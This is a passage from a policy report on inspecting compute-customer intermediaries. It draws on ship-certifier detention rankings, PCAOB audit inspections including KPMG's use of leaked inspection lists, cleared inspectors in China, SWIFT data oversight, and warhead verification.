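where N is the number of inspections and p is the detention rate that the Paris MoU tolerates, which is 2% for certifiers. N × p is the number of detentions a certifier with exactly that rate would expect. The last term allows for chance, with z set at 1.645 for 95% confidence, and the 0.5 corrects for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers. Replacing both plus signs with minus signs gives a lower limit, and a certifier with fewer detentions than that is significantly better than the 2% standard.

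The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections and 11 attributed detentions from 2023 to 2025. A 2% detention rate would give 5.46 detentions. The allowance for chance is 1.645 × √(5.46 × 0.98), or about 3.8, so the limit is 5.46 + 0.5 + 3.8 = 9.8, which the Paris MoU publishes as 10. The Bulgarian Register's 11 detentions exceed the limit, and its performance level is "low".

To rank certifiers within each level, the Paris MoU raises the tolerated rate one percentage point at a time until the certifier passes. At 3%, the Bulgarian Register's limit would be 13.3. Its 11 detentions lie about 35% of the way from the first limit to the second, so its published "excess factor" is 1.35. DNV had 26 attributed detentions, but from 18,350 inspections. Its lower limit was 335, so it ranks among the best, with an excess factor of −1.84.

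IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* reports that, from July 2026, the new ranking results feed into the risk profiles of individual ships. The Paris MoU uses risk to decide which ships to inspect, so an owner who picks a certifier with a poor record can expect more attention from inspectors. This gives owners some reason to avoid lenient certifiers. Hospitals get no such reason from the disparity rate, which CMS discusses with the accreditor.

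Small certifiers can escape a low ranking by chance. The Paris MoU ranks any certifier with at least 60 inspections in three years, and one with exactly 60 exceeds the limit only if it has four or more detentions. A certifier with a true detention rate of 4%, twice what the Paris MoU tolerates, would have only about a 22% chance of having four or more.

The formula also doesn't adjust for the types of ships a certifier covers. In 2025, ports detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%. These figures include detentions unrelated to certifiers, but a certifier with many old cargo ships will probably look worse than an equally careful one with new container ships.

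Three-year totals are also slow to show changes. In 2025 the Paris MoU saw an elevated number of serious faults for which certifiers were responsible and took this as a sign that some certifiers' work was getting worse, but the rankings had not yet changed. And the system covers only ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that a growing number of ships operate outside legitimate oversight, some with false flags or fraudulent certificates, and may pass along the coast without stopping.

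### What could count as a detention for compute customers

The 42% disparity rate for hospital accreditors and the 0.43% detention rate for ship certifiers don't show which group is more careful. State inspectors counted every serious fault that an accreditor had missed, while port inspectors count only faults that are serious enough to detain the ship and that they attribute to the certifier. The Paris MoU also has far more data, with 16,474 inspections in 2025 against CMS's 315 in 2019. Its members already inspect ships for safety, so ranking the certifiers takes little extra work.

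Port inspectors can judge a certifier by outcomes, without opening its files, because they board the ship and see what the certificate describes. A regulator that has promised not to open an intermediary's files, and receives only a "yes" about a compute customer, has nothing equivalent to inspect.

The closest equivalent to an attributed detention would be a customer that the intermediary approved but the authorities later barred, for a reason the intermediary could have discovered before approving it. The trading company with the hidden owner would count if investigators exposed the owner and the evidence was available when the intermediary approved the company, but a company that a sanctioned firm bought a year after the approval would not. As with ships, someone has to decide which cases are the intermediary's fault, and the intermediary will dispute them.

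Such cases would be very rare. If investigators discover 5% of false passes each year, the earlier intermediary, which approved all 10,000 customers including 100 bad ones, would have about five cases a year, or 0.05% of its approvals. That is roughly a ninth of the average rate of attributed detentions for ships. The Paris MoU's tolerated rate of 2% would be useless here, because even an intermediary that did no checks would stay far below it.

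The regulator could instead tolerate one case per 10,000 customers a year. Over three years, N is 30,000 and p is 0.0001, so the limit is about 6.3 and seven cases would give the intermediary a low ranking. If other bad customers replace those who are caught, the chances are:

| Intermediary | False passes at any time | Expected cases in three years | Chance of a low ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 100 | 15 | 99% |
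| Misses half of bad customers | 50 | 7.5 | 62% |
| Sells five passes | 5 | 0.75 | almost zero |

Outcomes, like file samples, could expose a very lax intermediary but not one that sold a few passes. Even the result for the lax intermediary depends on the invented 5% discovery rate. If investigators discover only 1% of false passes a year, the intermediary that approves everyone has a 3% chance of a low ranking. Nobody knows the real rate, and a low number of cases could mean that intermediaries are careful or that investigators miss many false passes.

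A regulator that used this measure should not count a case against an intermediary that discovers its own mistake and reports the customer, because doing so would discourage it from reporting the next one. The regulator should also compare intermediaries with similar customers. Otherwise an intermediary that specializes in small foreign startups would look worse than one that serves universities, and might drop honest customers to improve its ranking.

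To get more data, the regulator could run its own version of a port inspection. It could visit a random sample of approved customers and ask them to show who owns them and who pays their bills. The regulator could do this without opening the intermediary's files, and each customer would know exactly what it had shown the government. But the sampled customers would lose some of the privacy that the yes-or-no system promised them, and a front company with a rented office and a well-briefed manager might pass the inspection.

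## Inspecting audit firms: the record of the US audit regulator

Unlike port inspectors, who board the ship without reviewing the certifier's files, the US audit regulator reads the auditor's files and never examines the company. It has done this for more than twenty years, so there is a fair amount of evidence on what reading files can achieve.

Companies whose shares trade in the United States publish accounts with a signed opinion from an outside auditor. Investors see the opinion but not the evidence behind it, and the company pays the auditor. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress worried that auditors had grown too close to their clients (Kellogg Insight, *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, 2018). In 2002 it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised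 by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 of these companies. It inspects the rest at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) get the most attention because their clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

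### From the sample to the published report

An inspection starts with choosing which audits to review, according to the PCAOB's 2026 procedures. Inspectors choose some audits for their risk and others at random, usually from those the firm finished most recently. They concentrate on areas that are complex or where auditors often go wrong, rather than reviewing the whole audit. The firm has no say in which audits or areas they choose.

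The inspectors then read the audit team's working papers for those areas and interview the team. The working papers record what the auditor tested and how it reached its opinion, so they contain plenty of confidential client information. If something seems to be missing, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still see a problem, they send the firm a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in its report.

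George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes the remaining steps in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to ask the board to change it. After the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 more days to ask the SEC to review any finding before the public sees it.

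| Part of the report | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | Everyone |
| I.B | Other breaches of auditing standards or rules | Everyone |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence from clients | Everyone |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's own quality control | Everyone, but only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months |

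Part I.A calls the clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, and leaves out the industry if naming it would identify the company. A regulator of compute intermediaries could publish its findings in the same way. Nearly everything that led to the report stays secret by law, including the draft, the firm's objections and any request for SEC review.

PCAOB inspectors see far more than a regulator that receives only yes-or-no answers. They can review the auditor's files and what the company published, but they have no access to the company's managers or books. In the case of the trading company with the hidden owner, inspectors with the same access would be able to fault the intermediary for not checking the ownership declaration, but not to show that the declaration was false.

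A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which may still have been right. In 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 312 audits they reviewed at the six largest firms. Only one of the 312 led to a restatement, a correction of the published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The center, which represents the audit profession, infers that deficiencies rarely mean the accounts were wrong. It may be right, but a company restates its accounts only if someone finds an error, and inspectors can't search the company's books for errors.

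A regulator with a small sample can detect deficiencies more easily than false passes because deficiencies are more common. If 1% of an intermediary's approvals are false passes, a random sample of 64 files has only a 47% chance of including at least one. If 20% of its approvals rest on inadequate evidence, the same sample will contain about 13 of them, enough to estimate the true share at roughly 12% to 32%. Checking for deficiencies mainly helps catch lax intermediaries, since a corrupt one will probably keep an excellent file on any customer that paid for its approval.

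### Whether inspections improve audits

Nobody has assigned PCAOB inspections at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with backchecks in Gujarat. Every US firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection, so researchers can't compare inspected US firms with exempt ones either.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients' shares trade in the United States, but some governments, including China's for many years, kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, the safeguards against errors and fraud in their accounts. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less. The two groups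 did not observably differ before inspections began, so it is less likely that the better auditors simply happened to be in the countries that allowed them. But governments that kept inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also changed during those years, and auditors that gave more warnings might only have become more cautious.

DeFond and Lennox (2015) tried to distinguish better auditing from greater caution in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, a draft of a paper published in a journal in 2017. An auditor that finds a material weakness in a client's internal controls must issue an adverse opinion on them. DeFond and Lennox used reports for the financial years 2010 to 2013 to test whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had criticized their work on internal controls. They controlled for lasting differences between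 firms and for changes that affected every firm in the same year. When a firm's deficiency rate rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion for a client rose from 2.0% to 5.2%.

After critical reports, auditors were also more likely to give adverse opinions to clients that were misstating their accounts at the time, which wouldn't happen if the auditors had just become harsher with everyone. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that auditors did more work, although the increase was statistically significant only at firms the PCAOB inspects every year. The main weakness is that inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the deficiency rate may not represent a firm's usual work.

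Daniel Aobdia had better data because he spent two years as a researcher inside the PCAOB. For *The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* (2018), he could see which clients' audits the inspectors had faulted and, for the eight largest firms, how many hours each audit took. Kellogg Insight reports that hours on a faulted client's audit rose by 9% the following year compared with uninspected audits. Partners, the most senior staff, put in 20% more hours. Two years later, the client was less likely to restate its accounts. The auditors also spent more time on other clients that shared an office or a partner with the faulted audit.

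When an audit passed, however, as 72% of inspected audits did, its quality fell the next year and the hours spent on it fell the year after that. Aobdia attributes this to the team relaxing because passing lowers the chance of another inspection the next year. He still thinks the overall effect of inspections is positive, since the PCAOB inspected only about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms.

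Both changes may partly be a return to normal. Inspectors are more likely to fault an audit in an unusually bad year and pass it in an unusually good one, and the next year will tend to be closer to average. That wouldn't explain why auditors also worked longer on other clients. A regulator of compute intermediaries could keep them from relaxing after a pass by giving a file that has just passed the same chance of selection next time.

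Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) instead studied how investors responded to inspections. Inspections started later for most foreign audit firms than for most US ones, so the researchers could use the gap to estimate the effect. According to DeFond and Lennox, who summarize an early version of the paper, share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once inspectors had visited its auditor. That suggests investors trusted the figures more, though it doesn't prove the figures became more accurate.

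All four studies found that inspections changed how auditors behave, or at least how much investors trust them. But none measured how often an auditor's opinion was wrong, because nobody redid the audits from the companies' own books.

### The fall from 26% to 8%

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for each firm, along with the next two largest:

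| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the 2025 drop. Kramer estimates the odds of a drop that large occurring by chance at 1 in 6,000 for Ernst & Young and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together.

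The firms say their audits got better. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The Center for Audit Quality also sees real progress on problems that earlier inspections had identified. Deficiency rates had been falling before 2025, and Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings pointed to further improvement that year. The current chair of the PCAOB took office in February 2026, so the new leadership can't have caused those early results. BDO and Grant Thornton improved as well, which is evidence against the PCAOB having gone easy on the Big Four alone.

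Kramer suspects that the inspections became less strict, but admits that any explanation must be speculative because the process is secret. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. When the rate fell to 20%, the PCAOB published a press release and a staff study of the improvement, but it published no study of the much larger fall that followed.

Kramer also finds the dates of the reports odd. All four reports on the 2024 inspections had the same date. For the 2025 inspections, the KPMG and Deloitte reports are dated May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings. If the SEC had intervened instead, the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during the SEC's review, and none appeared. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used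 to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer doesn't accuse them of anything, but wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm.

The dates are weak evidence, since a dispute over one technical point could also delay a report. The size of the gap also counts against Kramer's theory. The Big Four had 20 deficient audits out of 256, and a rate of 14% to 17% would have meant about 36 to 44. The board or the SEC would therefore have had to clear some 16 to 24 audits that the staff had faulted. Inspectors could also have proposed fewer findings while Congress was considering whether to abolish the audit regulator. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because it began before the change of leadership, but the public figures can't show how much.

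### Why outsiders can't settle the question

Inspectors choose most audits for their risk, so the deficiency rate they find depends on their selection. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky. If 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 10%. Inspectors who open 50 risky audits and 14 others would find a rate of about 25%. If they open 14 risky audits and 50 others the next year, they would find a rate of about 10%. The published rate would fall by more than half even though the firm's work had not changed.

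Kramer's odds don't rule this out. They show only that luck is unlikely to explain the drop if inspectors chose audits in the same way both years.

The Center for Audit Quality, defending the firms, also warns that inspection results may not represent a firm's audits overall and may not be comparable from year to year. If so, a fall from 20% to 8% is also weak evidence that audits have improved.

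The PCAOB could resolve much of this by reporting the results for randomly chosen audits separately. A random sample of 20 audits per firm would give only a rough figure for each firm. Together, the 80 audits across the Big Four would be enough to track a large change over time. Outsiders would still need to know whether inspectors had started to accept weaker evidence, which the PCAOB could test by having inspectors regrade a few old files each year without telling them the original results.

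The PCAOB could also publish how many findings its staff proposed, and how many the board and the SEC removed, without revealing anything about a client. Congress would probably have to change the secrecy rules first. A government that sets up inspections of compute intermediaries could require these counts from the start.

### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would open

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better inspection results a priority, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting it. The SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what followed.

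The official brought confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. By then, KPMG had locked the working papers for all but two of those audits, and its staff apparently changed none of them. But they used the information to prepare some partners for the inspectors' questions.

In March 2016, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out a second list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had already signed its opinions on their accounts, but it could still change the files because auditing rules allowed 45 days to assemble the final versions. A small group reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested how the audit teams could change them. To hide this, the group told colleagues that it was collecting information on all 35 banks in an existing monitoring program.

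The PCAOB's 2016 inspection of KPMG produced no comments on banks' general allowances for loan losses, an area where inspectors had often criticized the firm. The PCAOB picked out two of the reviewed audits as examples of good work to learn from. After the leak came to light, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances in six of them. These were different banks, so the comparison isn't exact, but inspectors had clearly seen files that didn't represent KPMG's usual work.

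In February 2017, the same inspector passed on a list of 47 audits, most or all of them still in progress. A KPMG partner who received a warning suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached management, which told the PCAOB, and this ended the scheme. The inspection results had made KPMG appear to be improving.

The 2015 list did much less damage than the 2016 one because the audit files were already locked. KPMG has since started locking its files within two business days of issuing a report. Hashing would give a regulator of compute intermediaries similar protection. But locking files would not have helped in 2017, when the auditors could still do better work on the chosen audits and leave the rest unchanged.

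The regulator would be safer without a list that someone could steal. It could wait until the intermediary has committed to its files, then draw the sample using a random number nobody could have known beforehand. This doesn't work for customers it selects because of risk, since someone has to study them in advance. The selection criteria can also leak. KPMG had hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose, and the former official told the consultant how the PCAOB selected them.

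Staffing is another weak point, because audit firms want to hire the people who know how to inspect them. Even fewer people will be experts in vetting compute customers. A regulator could ban its inspectors from joining an intermediary for a year or two after they leave, but that might make inspectors harder to recruit.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The criminal cases failed after an appeals court narrowed the federal fraud laws in another case. Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* reports that prosecutors then conceded they had not shown that the leaked list was "property", because it had value only for regulation. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud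 Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that courts threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty and dismissed the indictments of two others. One of the four had already served eight months in prison. A government that relies on secret samples should therefore make it a specific crime to leak them.

### A weaker regulator and a new way of choosing audits

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. According to Kramer, the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and ordered a substantial reduction in staff. In August 2026, Cohn reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB was restructuring several offices and planned to close the one that represents investors. The PCAOB's $350 million budget for 2027 still needs the SEC's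 approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

Game theorists recommend that a regulator commit itself to an inspection rate in advance. US law does this only in part, because it sets how often the PCAOB must inspect each firm but lets the PCAOB decide how many audit files to review. With a smaller staff, the PCAOB could keep to the schedule and still review far fewer files. A law on compute intermediaries could set both the inspection schedule and a minimum number of files per inspection, and fund the staff to review them.

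The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to identify risky clients and areas that need more scrutiny. In April 2026 he called changing the inspections the board's top priority and said the board might inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He also wants inspectors to focus more on a firm's whole quality control system and less on faults in individual audits.

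One reason to try this is that a firm knows which of its clients keep poor records or argue about every adjustment, which inspectors would take months to learn. Another is that a fault in the firm's methods can affect hundreds of audits that no inspector will ever open. Aobdia found that quality improved most when inspectors faulted an audit and also criticized the firm's overall quality control.

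But the firm would then influence which audits the inspectors open, and the current procedures don't allow that. It could steer them away from its worst work, deliberately or because it hadn't noticed the problems. The large firms already inspect some of their own audits. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that partners could predict when they would be inspected and which of their audits the firm would choose. Teams put extra effort into those audits and were more likely to get a good rating as a result.

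In the published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi also report some benefits. They found some evidence that clients' accounts were more reliable in the year of an internal inspection. After a bad rating, the audit team worked harder on the client's later audits, but the accounts improved only where the PCAOB hadn't judged the firm's internal inspections deficient. After a good rating, effort returned to its old level. So a firm's own inspections seem to be most useful when an outsider checks that they work. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping one such check, a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports.

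A compute intermediary could also rate its own customers by risk. A careful intermediary would give the regulator useful leads, but a lax one might not know which customers were risky, and a corrupt one would give low ratings to customers that had bribed it. The regulator should therefore use these ratings only to add files to its sample, and keep drawing a random batch from the whole set. It could then check whether the customers rated low-risk had sound files. PCAOB inspectors can already make a similar comparison when a firm's internal inspectors have reviewed the same audit.

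### Who checks the inspector

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, approves its budget and can review its findings. This oversight is a strong check on unfair treatment of audit firms, but a weak check on lenient inspections if the SEC itself wants them to be gentler. Firms have good reason to appeal against harsh findings, while investors who would object to an omitted finding never learn of the omission.

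Kramer suggests two other ways to find out what happened to the 2025 findings. The law lets audit firms show their draft reports and comment forms to their clients' audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, so a committee could ask which findings disappeared and why. Congress could also demand the documents. Kramer argues that the secrecy rules don't apply to a congressional hearing, because they make an exception for public proceedings, but no court has ruled on this.

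Outside researchers can check an inspector too. The PCAOB reviewed Aobdia's papers for confidential details but could not stop him from publishing unwelcome results. His work showed that inspections had an unintended effect on audits that passed, an effect the PCAOB's published reports could not have revealed. But the PCAOB approves each research topic in advance, so it can block research on questions it does not want answered.

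None of these checks measures how many deficiencies the inspectors miss. One way to measure this is to give inspectors files with known faults and count how many they find, much as a regulator can send planted customers to an intermediary. Another is to have a second team inspect some of the same files without seeing the first team's results. A government that inspects compute intermediaries could do both with files its inspectors are already allowed to read, so no additional customers would lose privacy.

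## Cleared inspectors with limited access

The PCAOB can read audit files in the United States because firms there have no right to refuse. Many other holders of records can refuse, or have a government that will refuse for them. The usual compromise is to admit a few inspectors who have passed a background check and signed a secrecy agreement. They read the records on the holder's premises and take away only their findings.

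For compute customers, this would give the regulator more than a "yes" or "no" but less than free access to files. A cleared inspector could trace the hidden owner of the trading company in the earlier example, while everyone else at the regulator would learn only that the intermediary had wrongly approved one customer. But details that are easy to overlook determine whether such a visit is a real check.

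### What the two sides have to agree on

Suppose two cleared inspectors come to check 300 of an intermediary's 10,000 approvals. If the intermediary picks the files, it will pick ones that comply, and the inspectors will learn almost nothing. Letting it veto a few files is nearly as bad, because an intermediary that sold five approvals could hide all of them with five vetoes.

With view-only access, the inspectors read the files on the intermediary's screens and copy nothing, so nobody can leave with 300 customers' files. But re-performance gets harder, because the inspectors have to look up owners in company registries and sanctions lists that are outside the room. An online search would also show whoever runs the registry which companies are being checked. The inspectors could avoid both problems by bringing in a computer loaded with copies of the registries and lists, and leaving it there.

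Redaction means blacking out part of a record. Hiding a discount that the customer negotiated does no harm, but hiding the owners' names prevents anyone from checking the ownership. The holder decides what is irrelevant, so it could black out information that inspectors need. With view-only access to the original, inspectors can at least check whether the holder hid anything they needed.

Inspectors need to take notes, because without them they won't remember 300 files and will have nothing to show a court if the intermediary appeals. The notes could stay in a locked cabinet on the premises, and the regulator could take copies of only the files it faults.

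Inspectors who break a secrecy agreement usually face fines or prison, so the agreement needs an exception for reporting violations to the regulator. The holder will also want to read the inspectors' report first and remove any secrets. That is reasonable, but the holder could also remove embarrassing findings, so someone else should make the final decision about what to remove.

The penalty for refusing access also has to match the penalty for a false pass. If the fine is $33 million for a false pass but $100,000 for refusing to open a file, a corrupt intermediary will refuse whenever inspectors ask for the file of a customer that bought a pass. The regulator can prevent this by treating every refused file as a false pass. That would be harsh on an intermediary whose own government forbids it to open the file, which was roughly the position of Chinese audit firms for more than a decade.

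### American audit inspectors in China and Hong Kong

The PCAOB inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, because foreign companies with shares on US markets often use auditors in their home countries. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China Hong Kong determinations*, Chinese authorities insisted on a cooperative agreement before giving any access, and on reviewing the auditors' working papers before the inspectors saw them. Officials who review the papers first can remove anything they don't want inspectors to see. The PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, but in 2021 it complained that the Chinese side kept taking positions that stopped any agreement from being completed or fully carried out.

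In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act to penalize refusals of inspection. The law would ban trading in a company's shares on US markets if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

In August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the agreement's main terms. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its staff see complete working papers, keep what they need, and can question anyone who worked on the audit. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Chinese side may not redact papers it considers sensitive, but that the agreement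 allows view-only review. The PCAOB also brings its own stenographers to record testimony in English.

The PCAOB's second *FACT SHEET* (December 2022) describes how it then tested the terms. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies, because they would have learned very little from full access to audits of only small private companies. They also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, to see whether the authorities would release them. Both arrived on time.

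The firms learned of most of the selections before fieldwork began, so they had some time to tidy up. But the inspectors added one audit because of something a firm disclosed on their first day, and two more after the firms explained their work for other auditors.

In May 2023, the PCAOB reported deficiencies in all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Like the PCAOB's American findings, these don't show that the seven companies had false accounts. The inspectors chose the eight audits for risk and sensitivity, so the results also can't give a deficiency rate for Chinese auditing as a whole. The PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar numbers. But the results are good evidence that the inspectors had real access, because files cleaned up beforehand would probably have shown fewer deficiencies.

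China's securities regulator described the same inspections differently. According to the law firm Orrick (2022), it said that the Americans had obtained the documents through Chinese regulators and held interviews with China's "participation and assistance", and that China had altered some personal information in the papers. The PCAOB had said that the authorities withheld and redacted nothing. Perhaps the inspectors saw the originals on a view-only basis and took away altered copies, which would make both statements true. Outsiders can't check, because the agreement is not public, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The interviews are a bigger worry, because if an official was in the room, a junior auditor would have been less likely to say that a state-owned client had put pressure on the firm.

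In a statement carried by CCH, the chair of the SEC announced that China had complied, "at least in 2022". The access seems to have lasted. The PCAOB's web page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, which lists findings of blocked access, showed none in effect in 2025. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai in October 2026, while Washington was examining the agreement more closely. Caixin's Chinese-language report on the visit, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), says the American side repeated that it does not lower its standards for inspections in China.

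China gave the PCAOB access after more than ten years of talks, and within two years of a law that threatened to delist Chinese companies from US exchanges. The timing doesn't prove that the threat caused the change, but the PCAOB credits the law. A regulator of compute intermediaries could make a similar threat if customers could rent large amounts of computing power only through an accredited intermediary.

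### Searching bank transfers for terrorist finance

After September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records for tracing terrorists' money. In 2010 SWIFT started keeping some of those messages only in Europe, so the United States needed Europe's agreement to keep getting them. The resulting treaty gives several groups a limited view of the program, and their experiences have differed greatly.

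The independent overseers, one of whom is appointed by the European Commission, have the most power. Under the treaty, a Treasury analyst may search the data for a person only if existing evidence links that person to terrorism. The overseers can watch every search as it happens, review past ones, ask the analyst for more justification, and block a search that seems to break the rule. These powers are unusually strong, since most inspectors find a violation only after the damage is done.

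But the overseers deal with searches of data that the Treasury already holds. To get that data, the Treasury first sends SWIFT a request for all messages of certain types from certain countries, and Europol, the EU's police agency, has to confirm that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. In November 2010, Europol's data-protection inspectors, the Joint Supervisory Body, examined how Europol was checking these requests. On paper, the inspectors had excellent access. Europol had to show them every document and let them into its premises at any time, according to the *Fifth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2013).

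The inspectors' right to read every document didn't help much. According to their report, quoted in the emptywheel blog post *US Cheats on SWIFT Agreement with Oral Requests*, the Treasury's written requests were too abstract for them to verify whether the requests met the treaty's conditions. Treasury officials had given certain Europol staff further information orally, on the condition that nobody take notes. The inspectors found that this information had affected every one of Europol's decisions, but without a written record they had no way of learning what it was.

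Europol responded by introducing a standard form to record each adviser's opinion and the final decision, as EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* reports. The form shows who approved a request, but not necessarily why it was justified.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, examined six more requests in 2019 and found that Europol handled the checks well overall and paid close attention to detail (EDPS, 2019). But the Treasury justified its choice of countries and message types with a yearly analysis that Europol had never seen, so Europol was relying on the Treasury's account. The requests were also very long and changed little from month to month, and nobody marked the changes, so new material was easy to miss.

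Most surprisingly, nobody made sure that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request. The Treasury sent a copy to each, so Europol could in principle have approved one request while SWIFT answered a broader one. There is no sign that this happened, but the watchdog concluded that everything relied on "trust in the US DoT integrity" and on the Treasury not making mistakes. An easy fix would be for the Treasury to send both the same file, so that Europol and SWIFT could each calculate its hash and compare the results.

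Every few years, a European team also reviews the whole program together with the Treasury. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes a review that covered three years of searches. The team consisted of two Commission officials and representatives of two national data-protection authorities. They spent one day at Europol and two at the Treasury. All signed secrecy agreements with criminal or civil penalties, and they could read some papers only on the Treasury's premises. The Treasury read their report before publication to check it for classified or sensitive information.

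The Commission says these conditions did not hamper the team and that the report includes every issue it identified, which may well be true. The secrecy terms seem less of a problem than how little the team could test in two days. The team picked a random sample of searches, as the treaty requires, but sent the list to the Treasury before the visit. It also skipped a demonstration of the search system to leave more time for reading. An earlier team did not check the system or its log files at all, according to European Commission (2012). Reviewers who rely on the papers an agency shows them have to assume that those papers match what its computers did.

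Limits on what reviewers may report have also been a problem. In January 2015, the Commission defended a US refusal to let members of the European Parliament read a report on the program by Europol's data-protection inspectors, according to EUobserver. Europeans had written the report about a European agency, but it contained classified American information, so the elected politicians who might have acted on the findings couldn't see them.

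Europol also has a stake in the program it checks. Almost half of the leads from all searches go to Europol, and it made 52 requests of its own in the three years the review covered. A police agency that relies on the data has little reason to hold up the next delivery. An intermediary that earned fees from every approved customer would have the same conflict of interest.

All of these people were cleared to see secrets. The overseers could do the most with their clearance because they saw the reason for each search and could stop the search. Europol could refuse a request but didn't see the analysis behind it. For compute customers, the equivalent mistake would be to show a cleared inspector the intermediary's finished files but not the notes, calls and overruled warnings that preceded the "yes".

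### A red or green light on a warhead

Arms control has a harder version of the problem, because the inspector is not allowed to see the record at all. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each wants to know that the other's sealed containers hold real warheads and not scrap. A detector could check this through the container by measuring gamma rays, which plutonium gives off at characteristic energies. But the full measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

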